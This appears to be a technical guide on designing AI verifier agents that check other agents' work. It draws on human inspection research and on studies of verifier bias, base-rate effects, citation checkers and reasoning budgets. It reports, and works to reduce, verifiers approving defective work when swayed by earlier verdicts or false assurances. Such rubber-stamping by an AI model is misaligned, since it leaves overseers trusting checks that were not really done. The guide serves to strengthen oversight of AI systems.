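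The first reader's experience may matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish screenings in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The level of agreement had no measurable link to cancer detection, but the data didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

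It is easier to keep an AI verifier independent of the first opinion than a nurse. A developer can start a new session that contains no earlier verdict, whereas a nurse works beside the colleague who did the first check. But two copies of the same model can still make the same mistake in separate sessions.

### What to withhold and what to show

There is a strong case for withholding earlier verdicts, because they can sway both people and models and give the verifier no information about the work that it couldn't get by checking. There is less evidence that seeing an approval makes a verifier miss defects. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, and the English readers were not swayed towards passing women. In RI-Bench, though, a generic majority in favour of a paper was about as persuasive as one against it. False assurances and the incomplete record also led models to approve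 defective work.

The evidence on whether to show the verifier the producer's account is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* found more false alarms and no extra misses, while Liu and Gao's results suggest that an assurance can stop a verifier from checking. But their assurances came from an analysis tool, which a verifier may trust more than it trusts another agent. Withholding the account is unlikely to eliminate a general tendency to approve, since Andrade and colleagues still found one after removing the text the agents wrote.

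Some material makes the verifier's search easier, and hiding it would do harm. If the producer admits that part of the work is unfinished, the verifier should know. Warnings are also fairly safe to pass on, at least for code, because the models tended to check them. A reasonable division is:

| Material | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' verdicts, scores and comments | Withhold until the verifier has recorded its own verdict |
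| The producer's description of its diligence | Reduce to a list of claims to check |
| Assurances that something is safe or complete | Check each one in a separate call, then show the result |
| Warnings, limitations and unfinished parts | Show in full |
| Records that may have gaps | Let a program look up the entry, and have the verifier judge without it |
| Excerpts of evidence | Show, with a label naming what each one describes |

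The verifier can also describe what success would look like before it sees the producer's answer, as in Self-Grounded Verification. If it later reads the producer's account and changes a rejection to an approval, it should have to cite a new check that justifies the change. Otherwise the account could undo the benefit of the first, independent verdict, as may have happened when Liu and Gao's auditor reconsidered its verdict after reading the notes.

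A developer can test these choices by running the verifier on the same planted faults and sound items with and without the account. Only the items whose verdict changes show its effect. If the account made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance that n changes all go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^n, or about 3% for six changes. Six planted faults that the verifier catches without the account and misses with it, with no changes in the other direction, are therefore reasonable evidence that the account does harm.

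## Correcting for how rare the verifier expects defects to be

The value of a verifier's approval depends partly on how much of the work is defective. When nearly all the work is sound, nearly all approvals are right and many rejections are wrong, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to every verifier. People also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is still unclear whether AI models do the same.

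### What an approval is worth

Let p be the defect rate, H the hit rate and FA the false alarm rate. Then:

share of approvals that are right = (1 − p)(1 − FA) / ((1 − p)(1 − FA) + p(1 − H))

share of rejections that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)FA)

The table applies these formulas to H = 0.61 and FA = 0.10, the average rates of the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues tested.

| Defect rate | Approvals that are right | Rejections that are right |
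|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 5% | 98% | 24% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 6% |

The 98% alone makes the verifier look more reliable than it is, because 95% of the work was sound before the verifier looked at it. Approved work was 2.2% defective, compared with 5% of all work. Odds show the verifier's contribution more clearly. At every defect rate, an approval divides the odds of a defect by 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.61/0.10, or 6.1. If the odds start at 1 to 19, a defect is still less likely than not after a rejection, so a rejection is a reason to check the work again rather than discard it.

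These formulas require a defect rate, which a developer often doesn't know. The share of work that the verifier rejects, R, gives an estimate, because R = pH + (1 − p)FA. Solving for p gives:

p = (R − FA) / (H − FA)

If the verifier rejects 13% of the work, the estimated defect rate is 0.03/0.51, or 5.9%. But if its false alarm rate is actually 12% instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 2.0%. When defects are rare, most rejections are false alarms, so a small error in the false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. The developer therefore needs either a precise estimate of the false alarm rate, which takes many sound test items, or a random audit of the work itself.

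### Citation checkers when fabrications are rare

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) did this calculation for AI models that check scientific papers for fabricated or altered references. In their main test set, 54% of the references were faulty, a far higher share than in published papers. One audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The researchers used 2% of references as a realistic defect rate, but stress that the true rate is unknown.

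The table converts their error rates into counts for 1,000 references, of which 20 are faulty. The DOI lookup is a simple program that only tests whether a reference's permanent identifier leads anywhere.

| Verifier | Faulty references caught (of 20) | Sound references flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
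| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Gemini's flags are right more often than those of the other verifiers, but it misses more than half of the faulty references. About 1.1% of the references it passes are faulty, compared with 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Switching from Gemini to Opus would catch about nine more faulty references and wrongly flag about 100 more sound ones. The switch is worthwhile if catching one faulty reference outweighs raising about 12 false alarms. A conference with few people to check flags might choose Gemini, while an author checking their own paper might prefer Opus.

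The defect rate barely affects which verifier's flags are most often right, because that ranking depends on the ratio of each verifier's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. But it does affect whether the flags are usable. Opus's flags are correct 3% of the time when 0.5% of references are faulty, and 72% of the time when 30% are.

Giving a verifier search tools can cause more false alarms if it treats a failed search as proof of a defect. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 query citation databases, its hit rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43% with a citation-checking tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, even though no database is complete.

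The researchers reproduced the problem with a program that searched three databases by title. When the program flagged references missing from any of the databases, its hit rate was 84% and its false alarm rate was 73%. When it flagged only references missing from all three, the false alarm rate fell to 5%, but the hit rate fell to 25% because an altered reference often keeps the title of a real paper.

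A two-stage design did much better. A rule-based tool settled the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model, giving a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%. At a 2% defect rate, about 35% of the items it flagged would be defective. The researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they regard its measured performance as an upper bound.

Such calculations also go out of date. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false alarm rate on the same references rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to drift in the hosted service.

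All these figures hold only if a verifier's hit and false alarm rates are the same at every defect rate. That was a reasonable assumption here because the models judged each reference in a separate call and couldn't tell how common faulty ones were, whereas human inspectors usually can.

### Why people miss rare defects

Between 1968 and 1973, researchers including Harris, Fox and Haslegrave, and Drury and Addison studied how defect rates affect factory inspectors. In the best-known demonstration, which came later, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). A test with targets in half the bags would therefore have understated the miss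 rate in a realistic queue by a factor of about four.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, measured the effect in 141 students who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate averaged 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. People differ greatly at this task. In an earlier study they cite, three of the 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

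Experience doesn't protect against the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed it too.

The largest synthesis so far, a July 2026 meta-analysis titled *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons between a low target rate (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher at the low rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.1), but sensitivity did not reliably change. The criterion shift grew with the gap between the two rates, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies found larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

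According to the leading explanation, when targets become rare, people require more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. Peltier and Becker's data fit the idea that people give up sooner. Students who spent longer on displays without a target were much better at finding rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79. In a verifier agent, requiring more evidence would cause failures of decision, and stopping sooner would cause failures of search.

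A higher criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Under the equal-width model of signal detection, the criterion that minimises the expected harm is:

c = ln(((1 − p)/p) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)) / d'

If both errors do equal harm and half the work is defective, the best criterion for a verifier with the terminal agents' sensitivity of 1.56 is zero. At a defect rate of 5%, it is ln(19)/1.56, or about 1.89. A verifier with that criterion would miss 87% of the defects but still make fewer errors in total than one with a criterion of zero, because it would reject only 0.4% of the sound work. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at the same 5% defect rate is zero again. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem mainly where misses are much more harmful than false alarms, as in cancer screening and in most verification of finished work.

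### Remedies tried on people

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect. According to Peltier and Becker, only inserting bursts of frequent targets raised detection of rare ones. In the experiment, as described by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers searched 1,000 images of bags, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Ten blocks of 40 extra images, half of which contained a target, interrupted the task, and the volunteers received feedback on these images. The miss rate on the ordinary images fell to the level seen when half the bags contained a target, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. In two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, bursts improved sensitivity as well.

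Chen and Howe also describe an experiment that added frequent decoys to the images. A frequently shown tool helped people find a rare tool, but a frequently shown water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

In January 2026, Becker and colleagues tested probe trials, which are planted targets scattered one at a time through the work. In one experiment, 81 students searched for two rare letters, a T and an O. Adding 50 probes to 150 ordinary displays raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the gain came from the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes. Its hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the other letter's rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, the hit rate did not rise for a letter that never appeared in the probes.

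Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the probes mainly drew people's eyes towards shapes like the planted target. With probes, the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but people examined no more items on empty displays and were no better at recognising a target once they looked at it. If this holds for code review, planting only date bugs would make a human reviewer better at finding date bugs and little else.

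Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference the planted images caused.

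Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. Volunteers searched noisy images for a T, which stood in for a tumour. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. This raised the target rate from 4% to 44%. A reviewer examined whatever the reader marked, and a second reviewer examined anything the first reviewer dismissed.

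The readers knew about the planted targets and searched harder, taking an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear instead of 13.5. The odds were about 9 to 1 that hits had risen and 6 to 1 that false alarms had, but only about 3 to 1 that sensitivity had improved. A second experiment with more tumour-like shapes also produced more hits and false alarms, with about the same sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but with only 14 first readers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a small benefit.

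Pressure to avoid misses has much the same effect. Kunar and colleagues had 60 volunteers search mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. That group then missed fewer tumours but raised more false alarms than a group given no feedback, and its ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not differ significantly. Falsely telling another group that it was doing better than average changed nothing. In a follow-up, they gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose.

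Other incentives have had mixed results. In the same series of experiments, having people sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses of rare letters but not of tumours. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed tumours. Kunar and colleagues cite another experiment in which paying people for correct answers and penalising them for misses reduced the low-prevalence effect.

Feedback on ordinary items can make the effect worse. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when people were told after every item whether they had been right, although the 95% range is wide (0.1 to 1.9). When defects are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms correct approvals, so people learn from it how rare defects are. The feedback in bursts and probe trials, by contrast, comes from items that often or always contain a target, which makes targets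 seem more common. A manager who tells inspectors the outcome of every item may therefore cause them to miss more defects.

Without feedback, people can shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to put items in it that they had previously left out. An inspector who almost never sees a real defect might likewise start rejecting harmless blemishes. This reversal hasn't appeared reliably in search tasks, where withholding feedback has only weakened or removed the usual shift.

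Many remedies that seem sensible have failed to reduce people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Becker and colleagues list forced delays, displays shown one half at a time, and live eye tracking that showed people which areas they had not yet searched. Studies have found mixed results on whether having two people search the same images helps.

Researchers removed the low-prevalence effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then picked an item from every display, even when no target was present. When researchers in a later study also asked whether the chosen item really was the target, the effect returned. A developer could similarly ask an AI verifier to name the most suspicious part of the work before it gives a verdict. This might improve the search, but the human result suggests it would not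 correct the decision.

### How a model could form an expectation

A human inspector learns how common defects are from the items they have already inspected. A verifier that keeps no memory between sessions can learn this only from its prompt, other items in the same session, or its training. A test of one of these sources shows little about the others.

The best evidence on how models respond to a rate stated in the prompt comes from a task other than verification. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (November 2026) asked small open-weight models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts said that about 20% of the texts were AI-generated, and others said 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both figures. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average,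 in no consistent direction. A stated rate therefore shifts these models' criterion, much as a real rate shifts people's.

The models often shifted by the wrong amount. When the stated share of AI-generated texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's odds that any given text is AI-generated rise 16-fold, a shift of 2.77 on a natural-log scale. Six base models, not yet trained as assistants, shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After that training, five of them overreacted, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21. The shift also depended on wording. In the trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. The trained models may overreact partly because they give more extreme probabilities in general.

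Suppose a developer tells a verifier that 5% of the work is defective. Compared with an even split, the log-odds of a defect should fall by ln(19), or 2.94. A verifier that shifted twice as far would behave as if the defect rate were about 0.3%, and one that shifted half as far would behave as if it were 19%. So a developer could state the true rate and still bias the verifier strongly towards approval.

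The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and most could barely tell the two kinds of text apart. They also had nothing to search beyond the text they were given. The experiment therefore can't show whether a stated rate would make a verifier agent run fewer checks.

In an August 2026 experiment (*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*), Mao had three small models repeatedly call a software tool that failed at a set rate, from one call in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest when one call in 20 failed, averaging 28.4 words. At the three lowest failure rates, they averaged 17 to 19 words. The models' stated confidence rose unevenly as failures became rarer, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between 70% and 100% at the lowest ones.

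The experiment did not measure detection, though its result might suggest that models pay less attention to very rare failures. A request to explain a failure reveals that there was one, and a short explanation can be as accurate as a long one. Chance produced no failures at the three rarest rates, so Mao added runs with a guaranteed failure.

The examples in a prompt may also affect how rare a verifier expects defects to be. If it sees nine approved samples and one rejected sample, it could infer that defects are rare. Laubrock gave models up to 16 examples, always half labelled human and half labelled AI, so the experiment did not test this. To be safe, a developer can use equal numbers of sound and defective examples and vary their order, since the label of the last example can sway the answer.

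A model that saw mostly sound work in training might learn to expect few defects and approve by default. This is speculation, because none of these studies varied the defect rate in training. Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers leaned further towards approval when the producer was stronger. That would fit a learned expectation that competent-looking work is sound, but it has other explanations.

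Training can also make a verifier expect defects to be common. The models that Kim and colleagues tested often flagged real papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% on older references to 76% on recent ones, as if unfamiliar papers were probably fabricated. Reminding models of their cut-off date reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the models then declined to give a verdict.

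### Testing for the effect directly

Direct tests of the low-prevalence effect in AI verifiers are hard to find. Testing people is slow, because an inspector must examine 10,000 items to encounter 200 defects at a rate of 2%. A developer can test a model faster by saving a session and continuing it many times from the same point.

The developer has the verifier review 100 items in one session, two of them defective, and saves the session. They repeat this in a second session with 100 other items of similar length, 50 of them defective. Each test item either contains a planted fault or is the sound original, and the developer gives it to a fresh copy of each saved session and to a new session with no history. The verifier therefore judges the same 200 faults after each history, without the 10,000 reviews it would take to include 200 faults at a 2% defect rate.

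If the verifier misses more faults after the mostly sound history, it is showing something like the human effect. The criterion and sensitivity show whether its verdicts have shifted, and the number of relevant checks in its log shows whether it stopped searching sooner. Comparing both results with the new session shows whether a long history of any kind does harm. The developer should run the test with and without feedback on the earlier items, because feedback made a large difference in people. The developer should also use several different histories, because a single saved session might be unusual by chance.

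### Planted faults for a verifier without memory

Planted faults help human inspectors by changing how often they expect defects. A verifier that starts a new session for each item retains nothing from earlier items, so planting faults in its queue can't make it more alert to the next one. The developer can still use planted faults to measure the verifier's miss rate, and can improve its later work by changing the prompt based on the results.

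For example, if the verifier for the date-reading program keeps missing faults in leap years, the developer can add leap years to a list of things to test. The list would do roughly what probe trials do for people, and could have the same weakness of focusing the search on listed faults at the expense of others. The developer should therefore also measure the miss rate on fault types that are not on the list.

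A developer could also imitate a burst of frequent targets by telling the verifier that half the work is defective. Judging by the results in people and by Laubrock's experiment, this would probably raise both hits and false alarms without improving sensitivity, but it is hard to predict how much it would affect a particular model. If the verifier returns a score, changing the cut-off has the same effect more predictably, and the formula for the best criterion shows which direction to move it. Neither method is likely to help with defects for which the verifier found no evidence.

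Some verifiers review many items in one session, perhaps because the items depend on each other. Planting faults among the items might keep such a verifier alert, but this is untested, and telling the verifier afterwards that a fault was planted would reveal that it is being tested. If the items are independent, starting a new session for each one removes the history of earlier reviews. Until a developer has measured how a model responds to a stated defect rate, it is safer to leave the rate out of the prompt and use it afterwards to calculate how likely an approval is to be correct.

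## Setting the time and computing budget for each check

People tend to give up searching sooner when defects are rare, but how long they search also depends on who sets the pace. Inspectors doing self-paced work decide when to move on, while a machine-paced production line gives them a fixed time for each item, whether or not they have finished. A developer sets the pace for an AI verifier by limiting its reasoning, the number of commands it may run and the time it may take. If the budget is too small, the search ends before the verifier reaches the defect. A larger budget costs more and can cause extra false alarms.

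### Machine-paced and self-paced inspection

In *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986), twelve students looked for flaws in a cross of letters on a cluttered screen. Six students saw each display for either half a second or one second, and the other six took as long as they needed. About half the displays contained a flaw. The table gives the share of correct answers, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

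| Flaws to look for | Half a second | One second | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | 88% | 95% | 96% (average 0.84 seconds) |
| Three kinds | 83% | 86% | 92% (average 1.36 seconds) |

Doubling the fixed time improved accuracy. Students who set their own pace did not do significantly better than those given one second, but with six people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The self-paced students' lead was largest on three kinds of flaw, and they took more than a second on those.

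Schlegel and Beneke describe an earlier experiment, by McFarling and Heimstra, that comes close to comparing a time limit per item with one per batch. Two groups inspected 255 slides of printed circuits. One group saw the slides at a fixed pace of about 12 seconds each, for a total of 52 minutes. The other group set its own pace but was asked to try to finish the batch in 52 minutes. The self-paced group found more defects and rated the task less uncomfortable. A limit on the whole batch lets an inspector spend less time on easy items and more on hard ones.

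Control over the pace may also matter in itself. Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, let some people delay the next circuit diagram while others saw the diagrams with the same timing but no control over it. According to Schlegel and Beneke, the self-paced people still did better. But people who believed they controlled what happened to them made fewer false alarms than others when self-paced, and more when machine-paced. This effect of personality has no obvious counterpart in an AI verifier.

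*The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed affected accuracy in much the same way whatever the product. But among the trained inspectors of computer chips whom Schoonard, Gould and Miller observed in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, the most accurate were also the fastest. Similarly, a model that uses fewer tokens than another may still be the better verifier, so measuring the effect of a budget requires testing the same model with different budgets.

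### How detection grows with search time

Inspectors' eyes move partly at random, so they may look at one place twice and never look at another. Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, give the chance that a random search finds a single defect by time t:

P(found by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

T is the mean search time. If it is 10 seconds, the results are:

| Search time | Defects found |
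|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 63% |
| 20 seconds | 86% |
| 30 seconds | 95% |
| 40 seconds | 98% |

Each further 10 seconds finds 63% of the defects that remain, so the gains shrink quickly. The mean search time depends on how much there is to search:

T = t₀ × A / (a × q)

Here t₀ is the time per glance, A is the area to search, a is the area the inspector sees in one glance, and q is the chance of noticing a defect within that glance's area. With three glances a second, a search area 15 times the area seen in one glance, and an even chance of noticing a defect, T is (1/3) × 15/0.5, or 10 seconds. Doubling A doubles T. If a verifier agent's search behaves similarly, a budget that suits a small test repository will be too small for a large one.

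A systematic search is more efficient than a random one. An inspector who never looked at the same place twice and noticed every defect they looked at could find all the defects in the time a random search takes to find 63% of them. It is hard to train people to search this way, but a verifier can keep a list of the files and requirements it has already checked.

Inspectors don't spend all their time on each item searching. Drury and Watson fitted the formula to data on steel bars and found that handling and other tasks took 1.33 minutes per bar, and that the mean search time was 1.45 minutes. An inspector with 2 minutes per bar would find 37% of the defects, and one with 4 minutes would find 84%. Saving a minute of handling would raise the 37% to 68%, but would make almost no difference to an inspector with 8 minutes.

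An uneven pace wastes time as well. An inspector who spent 2 minutes on half the bars and 6 minutes on the rest would find about two-thirds of the defects, compared with 84% at a steady 4 minutes. Spending more time on some items is worthwhile only if those items need it.

An inspector who has found nothing must also decide when to stop. If p is the defect rate, V the value of finding a defect and k the cost of each second of inspection, the best stopping time under this model is:

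t* = T × ln(Vp / (kT))

Suppose finding a defect is worth an hour of inspection and T is 10 seconds. At a defect rate of 5%, the inspector should stop after about 29 seconds, which is long enough to find 94% of defects. At 0.5%, the inspector should stop after about 6 seconds, which is long enough to find only 44%. Stopping early when defects are rare can therefore be sensible, unless a miss does great harm. Drury and Watson use the calculation to show what pressures inspectors work under, and stress that they don't want anyone to weigh the cost of an air disaster against an inspector's wages.

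### Why extra time helps search more than decision

Drury and Watson estimate that once an inspector is looking at a possible defect, looking for longer stops helping after the first second or two. To decide more accurately, the inspector needs new evidence, for example from measuring the mark or lighting it from another angle. For the date-reading program, this would mean running the function with 29 February as the input instead of rereading the same line of code.

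Searching longer can also cause false alarms, because the inspector has to judge more harmless oddities. Suppose a verifier wrongly treats 5% of harmless oddities as defects. If it finds one such oddity in a sound piece of work, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If it searches longer and finds four, the chance is 19%, although its judgement is no worse. See and colleagues warn that too little time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms.

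### What sets the pace for a model

Several limits restrict how much checking a model can do on each claim, much as the speed of a conveyor belt restricts how long an inspector can examine each item. Some of them are limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | The verifier compares less of the material in front of it, or never reaches a verdict |
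| Tool calls | It opens fewer files and runs fewer tests |
| Items per prompt | It has less reasoning to spend on each item |
| Context length, the amount of text it can take in at once | Evidence from early in the session may no longer fit |
| Deadline | Slow tests don't finish |

Reasoning tokens and tool calls are not interchangeable. More reasoning can help a verifier find a contradiction between two documents it has read, but the verifier needs a tool call to see the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

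*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how reasoning affects AI judges' ability to notice when a clinical note leaves something out. Each incomplete note was paired with a complete version. Without reasoning, one prompt, selected by an automated search, scored 0.546 on a paired comparison of the notes. With high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens, it scored 0.669, but the judge still caught only 32.1% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.1% of the complete notes.

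Reasoning raised the best hand-written prompt's score of 0.635 by only 0.013, which could be chance. That prompt may already have spelled out comparisons that the other prompt left to the model's reasoning. The hand-written prompt was clearly ahead without reasoning and slightly behind with it, so a developer should set the reasoning budget before choosing between prompts. Some problems also persist with more computation. Agreement bias, for example, remained when Andrade and colleagues gave a verifier a long reasoning budget.

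A small budget can make verification counterproductive. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer 1,000 questions about financial reports with budgets from 250 to 42,000 tokens. One system answered in a single call, and the other planned, searched and verified first. With 1,000 tokens, the single call was right 18% of the time and the verifying system almost never, because planning left too few tokens for an answer. From 1,500 tokens, the verifying system was more accurate, and at the largest budgets it was right about 44% of the time, against 40% for the single call. These figures measure correct answers, not detected errors, but a verifier's planning uses up its budget in the same way, much as handling the steel bars used up the inspectors' time.

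A model can also use up its budget before it gives a verdict. When Kim and colleagues tested newer models as citation checkers, one version of Qwen3.5 returned an empty reply about 40% of the time because its reasoning had used the whole budget. *SLMJury* (2026) compared limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens and found that models that always reason first couldn't produce any verdict within 10. If the software treats a missing objection as approval, it will approve work that nobody has checked. It should instead record "no verdict" and repeat the check with a higher limit.

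There is less evidence about limits on tool calls. Ugare and Chandra's template nearly tripled the number of steps a model took and improved its accuracy, but it also changed what the model looked for, so the extra steps may not have caused the improvement.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that models reviewing more actions at once rejected more of them, sound ones included. They told faulty actions from sound ones best when they reviewed only one or two at a time. Putting several items in one prompt saves repeating the instructions, but a developer should first check that batching doesn't raise the false alarm rate.

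When a verifier reviews many independent items, a shared budget lets it spend more on the difficult ones, as in McFarling and Heimstra's experiment. But the verifier could use up the budget on the first few items. Reserving a minimum for each item and sharing the rest avoids this.

### Selective verification

Selective verification runs checks only where they are likely to matter. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents as they worked. A small model scored each action the agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent suggested alternatives and the small model picked one. The table shows results for an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7, averaged over repeated runs of 500 tasks.

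| What was checked | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, by an untrained small model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Low-scoring steps, by a trained small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

With a second agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective checking raised the share of solved tasks from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. This gain of 1.7 percentage points is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the costs leave out the small model's computation. The saving compared with checking every step is much clearer.

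The choice of steps to check may matter more than the number checked. In single runs, the agent solved 75.0% of the tasks when the verifier checked every fifth step and 76.6% when it checked only the steps where the agent was finishing its work, about 4% of the total, though that difference could be chance. On a subset of 202 tasks, one trained version of the small model solved 72.3% when it checked 0.5% of the steps but 67.2% when it checked all of them, slightly less than the 68.5% solved without any checks. Checks can do harm here because the verifier may replace a good action with a worse one.

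*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when a model should reconsider an answer, counts these two effects separately as "helpful fixes" and "harmful flips". The change in accuracy over N answers is:

change in accuracy = (helpful fixes − harmful flips) / N

If a second look at 200 verdicts corrects 12 and turns 7 correct ones wrong, 19 verdicts change but accuracy rises by only 2.5 percentage points. The paper recommends tuning the budget for the first attempt before adding second looks at selected verdicts.

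Zou and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent solved, not how many defects a verifier missed. Selective verification of finished work lets through every defect in the part that isn't checked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes are defective, and a full check catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes. The table compares three ways to use the full check.

| Changes checked | Defects caught | False alarms |
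|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 95 |
| The 200 riskiest, containing 35 defects | 28 | about 17 |
| 200 at random, containing 10 defects | 8 | 19 |

Choosing the riskiest fifth keeps 70% of the detections while using a fifth of the budget, but lets 12 more defects through. The result depends on how well the developer can predict risk. A verifier's confidence may be a poor guide, since Qwen was about equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts in the restaurant experiment. A developer could instead use facts about the change, such as whether it alters a function that many other files call.

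A developer can give safer work a smaller budget instead of skipping it. Under the random-search model, a change that is ten times as likely to be defective should get T × ln(10), or about 2.3T, of extra search. If T is five tool calls, that means about 12 more calls, not ten times as many.

### Fatigue and the limits of long sessions

Time limits for human inspectors also have to allow for fatigue and boredom. In laboratory vigilance tests, people detect fewer signals as the session goes on, and about half the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. The evidence from real inspection is mixed. Drury and Watson describe a study of 45 experienced aircraft inspectors who searched for cracks for about four hours, taking breaks when they wanted. Their hit and false alarm rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves. By contrast, the detection rate of two chicken carcass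 inspectors rose from 67% to 70% over the first 25 minutes, then fell to about 57% after 85 minutes. Farmers looking for weeds from a helicopter found about 90% of them in half-day morning sessions and 54% in the afternoon.

Drury and Watson consider 20 to 30 minutes of continuous inspection a prudent limit when conditions are poor and errors are serious. See and colleagues cite a limit of two hours.

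Models have no established counterpart to fatigue or boredom. A verifier that starts a new session for each item is in the same state for the thousandth item as for the first, so a break would not help. A verifier that checks many items in one session may still get worse as it goes, because earlier evidence no longer fits in the context, its past approvals affect its verdicts, or little of the budget is left. Rechecking the last items in a new session with a full budget would show whether the session caused the decline or those items were harder.

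### Finding the point where detection levels off

A developer can find a suitable budget by testing the verifier on claims with planted faults and on the sound originals. The steps below measure the budget in tool calls, but the same method works for reasoning tokens or time.

1. Run the verifier on every item with a generous budget. For each planted fault, note in the log the tool call that first produced evidence of it.
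2. Plot the share of faults for which the evidence had appeared by each call. This shows how search improves with the budget, but not whether the verifier would have judged the evidence correctly.
3. Rerun the test with real limits, such as 8, 16 and 32 calls, and record misses, false alarms and missing verdicts at each.
4. Choose the smallest budget beyond which the extra detections are not worth the added cost and false alarms.

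The first two steps save many runs, and a study of people gives them some support. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, measured how detection improves with time in two ways, by letting twelve people search until they finished and by stopping them at fixed times. The two methods differed significantly in only one of fifteen comparisons. The third step is still necessary because a model may behave differently if it is told its limit, for instance by skipping a slow test.

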